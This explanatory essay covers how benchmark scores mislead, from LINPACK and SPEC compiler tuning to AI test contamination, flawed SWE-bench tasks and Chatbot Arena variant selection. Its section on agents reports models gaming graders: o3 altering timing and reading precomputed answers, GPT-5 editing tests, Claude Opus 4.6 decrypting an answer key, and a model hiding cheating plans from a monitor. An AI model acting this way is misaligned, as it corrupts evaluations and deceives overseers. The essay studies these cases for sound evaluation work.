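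A benchmark made of checkable tasks leaves out work whose goal is vague at the start or whose result shows only after months. It also tends to leave out work that depends on other people or on physical things. Eriksson and colleagues make the related criticism that most AI benchmarks test a model once, on text, while people use models repeatedly and together with other systems. Training on checkable tasks does improve performance on other work, as a student who learns mathematics may get better at planning. But researchers have to measure how much carries over, and they again lack inexpensive ways to grade the other work.

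This suggests that some test scores for dangerous abilities are more trustworthy than others. Breaking into a computer is a well-specified task with a clear sign of success, so a hacking test can closely resemble a real attack, although a real target has defenders who react. Making a biological weapon takes months of laboratory work that no program can grade, so tests in that field rely on written questions. A model may score far higher on those questions than its practical help would justify, which is one reason to run uplift trials with people. Benchmark scores can also understate the danger, because they may not reflect a dangerous skill that has no automatic grader, such as manipulating an employee over several weeks.

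## Tuning the product to the test

LINPACK became a poor guide to scientific work mainly because the test stayed the same as hardware changed. Manufacturers also deliberately change their products to get better scores. This is called benchmark-specific tuning when the change does little or nothing for other work. Such tuning is often hard to identify because changes that speed up a test program usually speed up some other programs too.

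### What LINPACK entrants may change

*Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) gives the rules for three versions of LINPACK. In the oldest, which has 100 equations, entrants must run the Fortran program unchanged, including the comments. The rule covers comments because programmers could use specially marked ones to give instructions to the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), for example that a certain loop was safe to run on vector hardware. The score therefore shows how fast a machine runs a program that its user has written and compiled without tuning it for that machine.

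Entrants could still choose the compiler's settings, and some chose very specific ones. DEC's results for its Alpha computers list a setting that names daxpy, the routine that does most of the arithmetic in this version of LINPACK. The setting makes the compiler copy the routine into the code that calls it, which saves the time spent on repeated calls. Users could do the same for their own programs, but would first have to find out which routine to name.

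Better compilers also raised scores on old hardware. Netlib lists the Cray-1 at 12 million flop/s on this test in 1983. Ten years later, Dongarra's report listed the Cray-1S, which ran at the same clock speed, at 27 million. Better compilers were probably the main reason, and they would have sped up many other Fortran programs too.

The version with 1,000 equations lets entrants replace the solver with any method they like. They only have to keep the part of the program that creates the matrix, checks the answer and calculates the speed from the standard operation count. Dongarra wanted to show what careful programming could get out of the hardware, and he printed the results of both versions side by side. These are his figures for the Cray C90, in millions of flop/s:

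| Test | 1 processor | 16 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equations, source code frozen | 387 | 479 |
| 1,000 equations, free choice of solver | 874 | 9,715 |
| Peak speed | 952 | 15,238 |

With 16 processors, the machine reached 3% of its peak speed on the frozen program and 64% when programmers could choose the solver. Part of this difference comes from the size of the problem, since 100 equations are too little work for 16 processors. The rest comes from programming effort, and a buyer who saw only the higher number would not know how much effort it had taken.

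A free choice of solver also tempts entrants to save time by calculating less accurately. The rules therefore require that

‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x‖ n ε)

stay close to 1. The numerator is the error left in the equations, ε is the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10^−16, and the bars stand for a measure of the size of a matrix or vector. Dongarra and colleagues describe this as a guard against optimization so aggressive that it makes the answer wrong.

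Even 1,000 equations were too few for machines with hundreds of processors, so in HPL entrants choose the problem size as well as the code. Netlib advises them to fill about 80% of the memory, try block sizes between 32 and 256, and arrange the processors in a nearly square grid.

HPL excludes some methods, the best known of which is Strassen's. To multiply two matrices, Strassen's method splits each into four blocks and uses seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. The same method can be applied to each of the seven, so five rounds leave (7/8)^5, or 51%, of the original multiplications. But LINPACK's formula uses the full operation count for every entrant. Leaving aside the extra additions, an entrant who used Strassen's method could finish in about half the time and score almost twice the real speed. According to Netlib, the numerical error can also be 10 to 100 times as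 large.

Dongarra and colleagues say that two newer shortcuts are also off limits. One is to solve the equations in low precision and then refine the answer, and the other is to imitate 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Both have become attractive because chips built for AI have very fast low-precision units. Dataconomy reports AMD's argument that imitated arithmetic works well on HPL but can fail on simulations of materials or combustion. HPL's random equations are well-conditioned, so small rounding errors do not grow much, but the equations in those simulations are often not well-conditioned. AMD has an interest in this argument because it sells chips with strong 64-bit units. If AMD is right, a method could pass HPL's accuracy check and still be unsafe for other programs.

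The rule against Strassen's method has a different purpose, which is to make sure that a flop/s means the same thing for every machine. The method works for any matrix and multiplies large ones with less arithmetic, so some users may want it. The rules can therefore exclude a useful improvement while allowing a setting that names one routine in the test program.

### The matrix300 case

SPEC, an industry consortium that publishes processor benchmarks made from real programs, released its first set of ten programs in October 1989. A machine's score on each program was the time a VAX-11/780, an older minicomputer, took to run it, divided by the time the tested machine took. Most of the ten were everyday applications, such as a compiler and a circuit simulator, but matrix300 only multiplied 300-by-300 matrices and spent 99% of its time in a single line of code.

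SPEC had included matrix300 to test the memory system. Each of its matrices takes up 720,000 bytes, too much for the caches of most workstations at the time, so the processor repeatedly had to wait for main memory. Several manufacturers then bought or developed compilers that could rearrange the work by blocking, which means working on small squares of the matrices at a time. HPL gets much of its speed from the same technique.

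*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a textbook on computer design, gives the results for an IBM Powerstation 550 with two compilers. The new compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast, which raised its score to 729.8. It also sped up nasa7, another program made of small mathematical routines, but had essentially no effect on the other eight programs, whose scores ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. Without the new compiler, matrix300 would have scored about 80, well within that range, so a buyer could easily have taken it for a typical program. Matrix300 had been chosen to exercise the memory system, but blocking removed most of its accesses to main memory, so it now hardly used that system.

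*Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a 1992 article by Case, calls the kind of optimization IBM used legitimate and useful in many settings, and instead faults the weight that matrix300 had in the overall score. By Amdahl's law, a program that spends 20% of its time multiplying matrices becomes 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/9) = 1.22 times as fast if that part runs nine times as fast. Matrix300 spent almost all its time multiplying matrices, so it greatly exaggerated a real benefit, and this one inflated result raised the average of all ten by about a quarter.

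The input data for matrix300 was also written into the source code as constants, so an aggressive compiler could do much of the calculation before the clock started. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suites, moved the input data of the remaining programs into separate files and doubled the number of programs to 20. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the new floating-point suite than on the old one, and Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored 17% lower. Removing matrix300 does not explain the whole drop, because SPEC added nine other floating-point programs at the same time.

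Manufacturers kept tuning for the tests, and by 1993 one was compiling a single SPEC program with a combination of 18 settings and using a different combination for each of the other 19 programs. Few customers would have had the time or knowledge to do that. SPEC later required entrants to report a result that used the same settings for all the programs in a suite.

### Processors designed around small programs

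A compiler is fairly easy to change, but test programs can influence the design of the processor too. Dhrystone, which Reinhold Weicker published in 1984, was a popular test of small processors for many years. Weicker collected statistics on how often ordinary programs assign values, make decisions and call procedures, then wrote a short artificial program that does these things in the same proportions. The program does no floating-point arithmetic and computes nothing useful.

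Dhrystone spends an unusually large share of its time copying and comparing pieces of text, all 30 characters long. A compiler that detects the fixed length can replace the general copying routine with a few instructions that move several characters at once. Compilers also removed calculations whose results the program never used, and these can make up much of an artificial program. Weicker and Rick Richardson released a second version in 1988 to prevent this.

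A processor designer could go further and add an instruction for text. AMD's 29000 processor, from the same period, had one that checks four characters at once, which helps find the end of a string. It was useful in other programs too, but it could improve a Dhrystone score much more. Suppose that work on text takes up 30% of the test and 3% of an ordinary program, and that the new instruction doubles the speed of that work. By Amdahl's law, the test runs 18% faster and the ordinary program 1.5% faster. A designer with room for only one new instruction might then choose this one over another that would help customers more.

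Larger programs reduced this pressure but did not end it. Gee, Hill and colleagues report in *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite* that some developers were designing to maximize SPEC scores even where this might slow down more realistic work. They simulated how the 20 programs in the 1992 suites use a processor's caches. Many ran almost entirely from an instruction cache of a few kilobytes, and none made much use of more than 128 kilobytes. But each SPEC program runs alone, while a real computer switches between programs and also runs its operating system. Earlier measurements had shown that this can more than double the rate at which a processor fails to find what it needs in the cache. A designer who relied on SPEC to choose a cache size could easily make the cache too small.

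### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

Early in 2024, SPEC attached a note about the program xalancbmk to results for servers with Intel processors. The program, one of ten integer programs in the SPEC CPU 2017 suite, converts XML documents into other formats such as web pages. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler sped it up "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", through a transformation with "narrow applicability".

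A change that depends on the documents in SPEC's files may do nothing for people who use xalancbmk to convert their own. This weakens the defense that Intel sped up a real program whose users would like it to run faster. Blocking, by contrast, would work on any large matrices.

The note was added to more than 2,600 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. Most came from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, and the compiler versions ranged from 2022.0 to 2023.0. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* cites an estimate by Michael Larabel of Phoronix that the change raised the overall score by about 9% when a machine ran one copy of each program and about 4% when it ran many copies at once. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten results (the tenth root of their product),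 so if only xalancbmk changed, its result must have risen by a factor of 1.09^10, or about 2.4, in the first case and 1.04^10, or about 1.5, in the second.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a server with two 60-core fourth-generation processors to one with two 60-core fifth-generation processors. The cores are essentially the same, but the newer ones run at higher clock speeds. The newer server is faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk, because its makers had used a later compiler without the optimization.

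SPEC annotated the old results but left them in its database, and it refused to publish new ones that used the optimization. By then Intel's current compiler no longer contained it. One of the annotated results was for a server from the Chinese manufacturer xFusion, which had merely used the compiler that Intel supplied. That result had been public since April 2023, so buyers could have relied on it for nine months.

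### Does the change help other programs?

SPEC had long required that optimizations work for more programs than its own. Its rules for the 2026 suites add specific criteria. They ban every "benchmark special", a method so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A method counts as one if it recognizes the SPEC program by a name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of that program's code or data, or if the method relies on information that could only have come from that program.

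A manufacturer can also show that a method is acceptable by finding at least one independent piece of real-world code that runs more than 1.75% faster with the method than without it, based on the median of ten runs each way. The code must not have been written or altered to resemble a SPEC program. If a method meets both descriptions or neither, the committee considers further evidence, such as whether the method works on very different kinds of code.

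Blocking meets this standard, and so does a better general compiler. Intel's optimization does not if SPEC's finding about the code and dataset is correct. The rules of HPCG, the sparse-equation test on which TaihuLight did poorly, apply similar reasoning to data compression. HPCG's matrix is so regular that an entrant could work out an ideal compression scheme in advance. The rules forbid this because most solvers could not do it with the matrices used in practice.

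SPEC's question applies fairly well to AI: does a change in training improve the model on independent tasks, or only on the benchmark? It is harder to answer for AI, though. An engineer can switch off one optimization, rerun the program and compare the results, but a developer testing the effect of training data would have to train the model twice, with and without the suspect material. This is feasible for a small model but very expensive for a leading one. Outsiders can't retrain the model at all, so they usually change the test questions instead.

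### Contamination and how testers detect it

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. It is the closest AI counterpart to a compiler that contains parts of the test program, but it can happen by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes posts where people share benchmark questions, discuss them and publish solutions.

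One way to detect contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 problems in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions, and matched them to the originals in difficulty. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new questions. Models with a larger drop tended to be better at reproducing the original questions, which suggests memorization. The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop.

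Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Memorization is one possible explanation, but some models of that time may also have handled certain numbers less reliably than others. Altered questions can also miss contamination, because a model that learned the method from a leaked solution can apply it to new numbers.

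These comparisons also need enough questions. Suppose that a model solves 80% of the old tasks and 70% of the new ones. The standard error of the difference between two independent success rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 500 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is very unlikely to be chance. With 50 tasks in each, it is 8.6 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. Many tests of dangerous abilities have only a few dozen tasks, because experts have to build each one. Their authors can keep the tasks private, but may not have the resources to build a second set for checking.

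### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from which METR took its patches, had both contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keep the 500 soundest. The problems all came from twelve public Python projects. For a while, developers routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

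Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the automated tests required details missing from the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

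For example, the description of one problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, asks for diagrams that take account of type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests import a function called get_annotation, because the programmer who originally solved the problem happened to use that name. A model that solves the problem but calls its function something else gets no credit.

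The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The true limit may have been lower, since OpenAI had looked at only 138 of the 500 problems, or higher, since a model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

A model's training data can also contain details that help it pass a test. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning correctly placed the parameter's introduction at probably around Django 4.1. A skilled programmer without this knowledge would probably have failed. Faulty tests thus made contamination more useful, because the training data could supply the detail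 that the description left out.

OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description and official solution of each task, and 15 turns of conversation to find out what another model had memorized. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A further model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answer. All three tested models reproduced some original fixes or the wording of some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a change when given only the task's identification number.

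This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models do better on problems they have seen, without giving a figure for the overall effect. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. However, the faults in the tests are easy to check, and they reflect badly on OpenAI's own earlier review.

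OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer tasks and less sign of contamination. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted it for its public dashboard. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark as well and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed many of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while an automated review found it in 4.1%.

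Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less capable, and the two errors may not cancel out. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so either error could affect a safety decision.

### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A developer can avoid contamination and still train for a particular benchmark. Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which consist of tasks, the tools to work on them and an automatic grader. A well-known benchmark is a convenient template for building more environments. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) generated about 50,000 coding tasks by introducing bugs into 128 Python projects, leaving out the twelve projects that SWE-bench uses. A model they trained using these tasks solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a very good result at the time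 for an open-weight model of its size.

This is legitimate, because the model had to fix bugs in code it had not trained on, and fixing bugs is useful. But it had trained on tasks with the same programming language and the same kinds of problem description and automated test. Its score shows how well it does this sort of task after extensive training, and a buyer may want to use it for something quite different.

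SPEC would ask for a gain on independent code not written to resemble the test. The equivalent here would be a programming job in another language, or a change that needs a maintainer's approval. The high rejection rate that METR found among passing patches fits the idea that training has focused on the tests, but does not prove it, because a model never trained on such tasks might also write working patches that a maintainer dislikes.

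Developers have little commercial reason to train a model to score high on tests of dangerous abilities. But hacking tests often use the same format as public security competitions, in which players look for a hidden string, and developers may train on such competitions to make their models useful to security professionals. A higher score could then partly reflect familiarity with the format, which differs from real attacks because real attackers aren't usually told that a weakness exists or given a signal when they find it.

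### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Somebody has to put a benchmark special into a compiler, but an AI agent can find a shortcut on its own, even in the middle of a test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how o3, given a task to make a program run faster, raised its score without doing the work. In some attempts the model altered the way the test measured time. In another it searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that.

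The rate depended heavily on the tasks. METR found such behaviour in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could usually see how the grader worked. On one of these tasks, it took a shortcut in every attempt. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no each time.

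Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the tendency more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the automated tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, such as by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in one version of the experiment. When the researchers hid the tests from the models, cheating fell to nearly zero. The cheating rate in ordinary testing is presumably much lower than 76%, because most tasks have an honest solution.

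A model can also find shortcuts outside the test. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of 1,266 questions whose answers a model has to find on the web. On two of them, after long and fruitless searches, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that it was probably being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the published answer key. Two questions hardly affect the score, but the designers had encrypted the answers to keep them out of training data, and the encryption did not stop a model that could find the answers and write a program to decrypt them.

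A simple calculation shows how reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour. Suppose that a model tries a shortcut in 1% of its attempts and that the shortcut always satisfies the grader, while honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. Among the successful attempts, the share of shortcuts is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 9%

If training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, it will try the shortcut about 9% of the time in the next round, 50% in the second, and 91% in the third. Real training is more gradual, and developers look for shortcuts and remove them. But the shortcut can still spread this way as long as the grader accepts it, even if the developer doesn't want it or know about it.

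SPEC's rules assume an honest tester, and they work largely because a manufacturer can obey them. If Intel's managers forbid optimizations designed only for the benchmark, its engineers can leave them out, and SPEC can inspect the source code in a dispute. An AI developer can forbid its staff to train on a test and still end up with a model that cheats on it. Nobody can find the cheating by reading the model's billions of parameters, so testers have to read the record of what the model did, or have another model read it, and that takes time when there are thousands of attempts.

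Testers also have to decide how to count the shortcuts they catch. Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at hacking tasks, of which 20 succeed honestly, 15 use a flaw in the grader and 15 fail. The success rate is 70% if the testers accept the shortcuts, 40% if they count them as failures, and 57% (20 out of 35) if they leave them out. None of these figures is safe to rely on in a risk evaluation. Even the 57% could be too high or too low, because the model may have taken the shortcut on tasks it could not otherwise solve or on ones it would have solved easily. It is better to repair the grader and run those tasks again. The shortcuts are also worth recording, because finding a flaw in a grader takes some of the same skill as finding one in a real system.

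Training a model not to cheat can teach it to hide its plans instead. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second model read an OpenAI model's written reasoning, which often contained explicit plans to cheat. When they used these findings to penalize the OpenAI model during training, it still cheated in many cases but stopped writing down its plans. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that cheating had declined.

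## Choosing what to report and how to average it

A score can mislead even when nobody has tuned the product or leaked the questions, because whoever runs the measurements still decides which ones to publish, what to compare them with, and how to combine them into one number. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991) collected the tricks that supercomputing researchers were using when they made these choices. David Bailey, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote the article as mock advice to people whose new parallel computer cannot keep up with a conventional supercomputer.

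### Bailey's twelve ways

One trick is to do easier arithmetic. A 32-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 64-bit one, so a machine can move twice as many per second, and many machines of the time calculated almost twice as fast with them. Bailey advises quoting only 32-bit speeds and, better still, comparing them with other people's 64-bit speeds. Researchers could also choose a method that keeps the arithmetic units busy but takes longer to reach the answer. In a 2004 talk, also called *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses*, Bailey mentions a paper that calculated a Fourier transform directly, with 8n² operations, although the standard fast method needs only 5n log₂ n. For n = 1,024, the direct method needs about 164 times as many operations, so a machine could run it at ten times the flop/s and still take about 16 times as long.

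Another trick is to present the speed of a kernel as the speed of the whole program. If the kernel takes 80% of the running time and a new machine makes only that part 50 times faster, the whole program runs just 4.6 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

Researchers also published speeds they had never measured. Few laboratories could afford a full-sized parallel computer, so some researchers timed their programs on 8,192 processors and multiplied the speed by eight to get a figure for 65,536. This assumes that each processor loses no more time to communication as the number of processors grows, and whether that was true was one of the main open questions in the field.

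The largest group of tricks makes the rival machine look slow. A researcher could write the important routines for the new machine by hand in assembly language and run an untuned program on the Cray. The researcher could also use one processor of the Cray and imply that this was the whole machine, or time the new computer when it was idle and the Cray when it was busy running other people's jobs. Another trick was to compare the new machine with an obsolete computer, such as the VAX-11/780.

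The remaining advice is to change the subject. A researcher can report that all processors were busy nearly 100% of the time, even if they were mostly waiting for each other, or can show a video and not discuss performance.

In *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, Bailey (2009) explains that his main targets were scientists reporting on their own programs, though many readers thought he was attacking manufacturers. All the examples in the paper come from peer-reviewed papers.

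### Two plots and nine guidelines

One of these papers plotted the running time of a fluid dynamics program against problem size. Its four curves showed two versions of the program on a parallel machine and on a vector machine, and the parallel machine appeared faster at every size. According to the text, however, the parallel results were scaled up from runs on a machine one-eighth of full size. The parallel machine also seems to have used 32-bit arithmetic and the vector machine 64-bit, and one of the two programs for the vector machine had not been adapted to vector hardware. The vector machine's curves were perfectly straight across almost three orders of magnitude in problem size. Real timings hardly ever are, so each curve was probably a line drawn through a single measurement. In the 2004 talk Bailey concluded that at most four points in the plot were real timings, and by 2009 the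 count was down to two that clearly were.

A plot from a defense application misled in another way, although five of its six pairs of timings were real. Bailey gives the data behind it:

| Objects | Parallel machine | Vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 min 18 s | 16 s |
| 40 | 9 min 11 s | 26 s |
| 80 | 11 min 59 s | 57 s |
| 160 | 15 min 7 s | 2 min 11 s |
| 990 | 21 min 32 s | 19 min |
| 9,600 | 31 min 36 s | 3 h 11 min 50 s (estimate) |

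The vector machine was faster at all five sizes tested on both machines. But the horizontal axis ran evenly from 0 to 10,000 objects, which squeezed those sizes into the left tenth of the plot. The rest was two lines leading to the last pair of points, where the parallel machine was six times as fast. The estimate may have been fair, since it grows roughly in proportion to the number of objects and the measured times had been growing faster than that. However, the vector program was not optimized, so the plot is weak evidence about which machine was better for large problems.

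Bailey proposed nine guidelines. Researchers should publish only speeds they have measured, and should tune both sides of a comparison about equally. If they use a well-known benchmark, they should follow its rules. Elapsed time is the best measure. If they also quote flop/s, they should count only the operations that an efficient ordinary method needs, so that wasted arithmetic doesn't raise the figure. When they report how much faster a program runs on many processors, they should use a well-tuned single-processor program as the baseline and explain how they enlarged the problem along with the machine. They should disclose anything that would change a reader's interpretation, such as 32-bit arithmetic, and describe the hardware, software and tuning in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Abstracts, figures and tables should not mislead someone who reads nothing else, because managers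 who buy computers often don't have time to read more.

Researchers could ignore these recommendations. Bailey's 2004 talk lists five new tricks, including making dozens of runs and publishing only the best. Some years later, Georg Hager's *Fooling the masses with performance results on parallel computers* updated the list with sixteen "stunts", several of them unchanged from 1991. SPEC went beyond recommendations by requiring a baseline result.

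### Undisclosed budgets and weak comparisons in AI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, measured about 10% (Gülen, 2025). Both figures may be correct. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the higher one came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model do a lot of computing per question. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The two organizations may also have used different sets of problems, and the public release of o3 had less computing power behind it than the version OpenAI tested in December. Bailey's guideline about abstracts applies because most people heard the 25% figure without the conditions.

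The smaller o3-mini model had shown a similar gap. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with a Python tool, while it solved 11% in Epoch's own setup. Epoch suspected that OpenAI had used better tools or a larger computing budget, but it lacked "full insight into their methods", according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

Readers often can't find out what a tester did. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) opens with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. The testers had used different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results), and an afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then checked twelve well-known benchmark papers for the details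 a reader would need. None of the eight papers on agents disclosed what it cost to run the models, so a reader could not tell a single attempt from the best of a thousand. Some papers had also tested a model on only part of a benchmark without saying so, probably to save money. Only one person did the scoring, and many of the judgments were close, but there is little room for disagreement about the missing cost figures.

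The omission is common outside agent benchmarks too. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) examines twelve comparisons between general-purpose AI models and specialized ones. Only four of the comparisons control or report the computing budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting a curve of success against computing budget instead of one number. The researchers, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models budgets 10 to 1,000 times as large as usual, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On FrontierMath and several other tests, scores kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual limit. Newer models gained more from the large budgets, so comparing models at a small fixed budget can hide much of the progress between generations.

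With the whole curve, a reader can also find the point that matches a particular attacker's budget. McFadyen and colleagues note that the curve's upper end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve and its lower end shows what people with little money could do.

Weak comparisons can happen by accident. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a contest between three programs that automatically choose and tune a machine-learning model within a time limit. Two of the programs treated the limit as a hard stop. The third, which the researchers had written themselves, checked it only when deciding whether to start another round, so it could run over. The difference in results was extremely statistically significant, but this showed only that it was not due to chance. Reporting the time each program actually took would have exposed the problem.

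An AI developer can make a new model look better by comparing it with an obsolete rival, which needn't be as old as the VAX. Scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen so quickly that a new model of average quality could look like a breakthrough beside a competitor's model from the previous year. Benchmark tables should therefore give each model's release date and include the best rival available on the day of publication.

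### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Picking the best of many runs is most tempting when the failures stay private. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's 2025 results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model available to customers had all the published scores.

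Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied how this worked on Chatbot Arena, the website that turns visitors' votes into a score for each model. If model A has a score d points above model B, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%. The researchers collected data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. They found that some developers could enter several unreleased variants under false names, see the scores, and publish only the model they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants ahead of the Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and university laboratories none.

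Picking the highest-scoring variant raises the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. With 1,000 votes per variant, the win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points of score. The best of 27 equal variants will on average score about two standard errors, or 22 points, above their common true score.

Singh and colleagues also tested this by entering the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they say so in the paper.

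The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models in early 2025. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlap. LMArena estimates that selection adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The formula for equal variants gives about 14 points under those conditions, so LMArena's estimate is plausible. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. The size of the gain depends on how widely the variants' scores spread, and LMArena objects that the researchers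 chose that spread arbitrarily.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an error. Variants' scores differ partly by luck and partly because voters like some variants better. New votes remove the luck. LMArena regards the remaining difference as genuine improvement, and says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to please voters. But many readers take the ranking as a guide to general quality, and a variant that wins the most votes among 27 may have won by being friendly or talkative. Meta, for example, submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had customized for human preference, but released a different one to the public. LMArena said at the time that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

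Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of such data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that another AI model grades ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show a gain with human voters. This is true, although ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the site's.

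LMArena did not adopt the paper's first recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those of private variants. In its *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena at first promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of every privately tested model is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. The new rule deals well with luck, but readers cannot see how many variants a developer tried or how badly the others did. Willison had made the same complaint about LMArena's first reply. Arena also has money at stake. Its paid evaluation service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard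 everyone uses*.

### Success once, on average and every time

An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so testers have to decide how to score repeated attempts. If p is the chance of success on one try and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k tries = p^k

Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k. With ten tries they look like this:

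| Success on one try | At least once in ten | All ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

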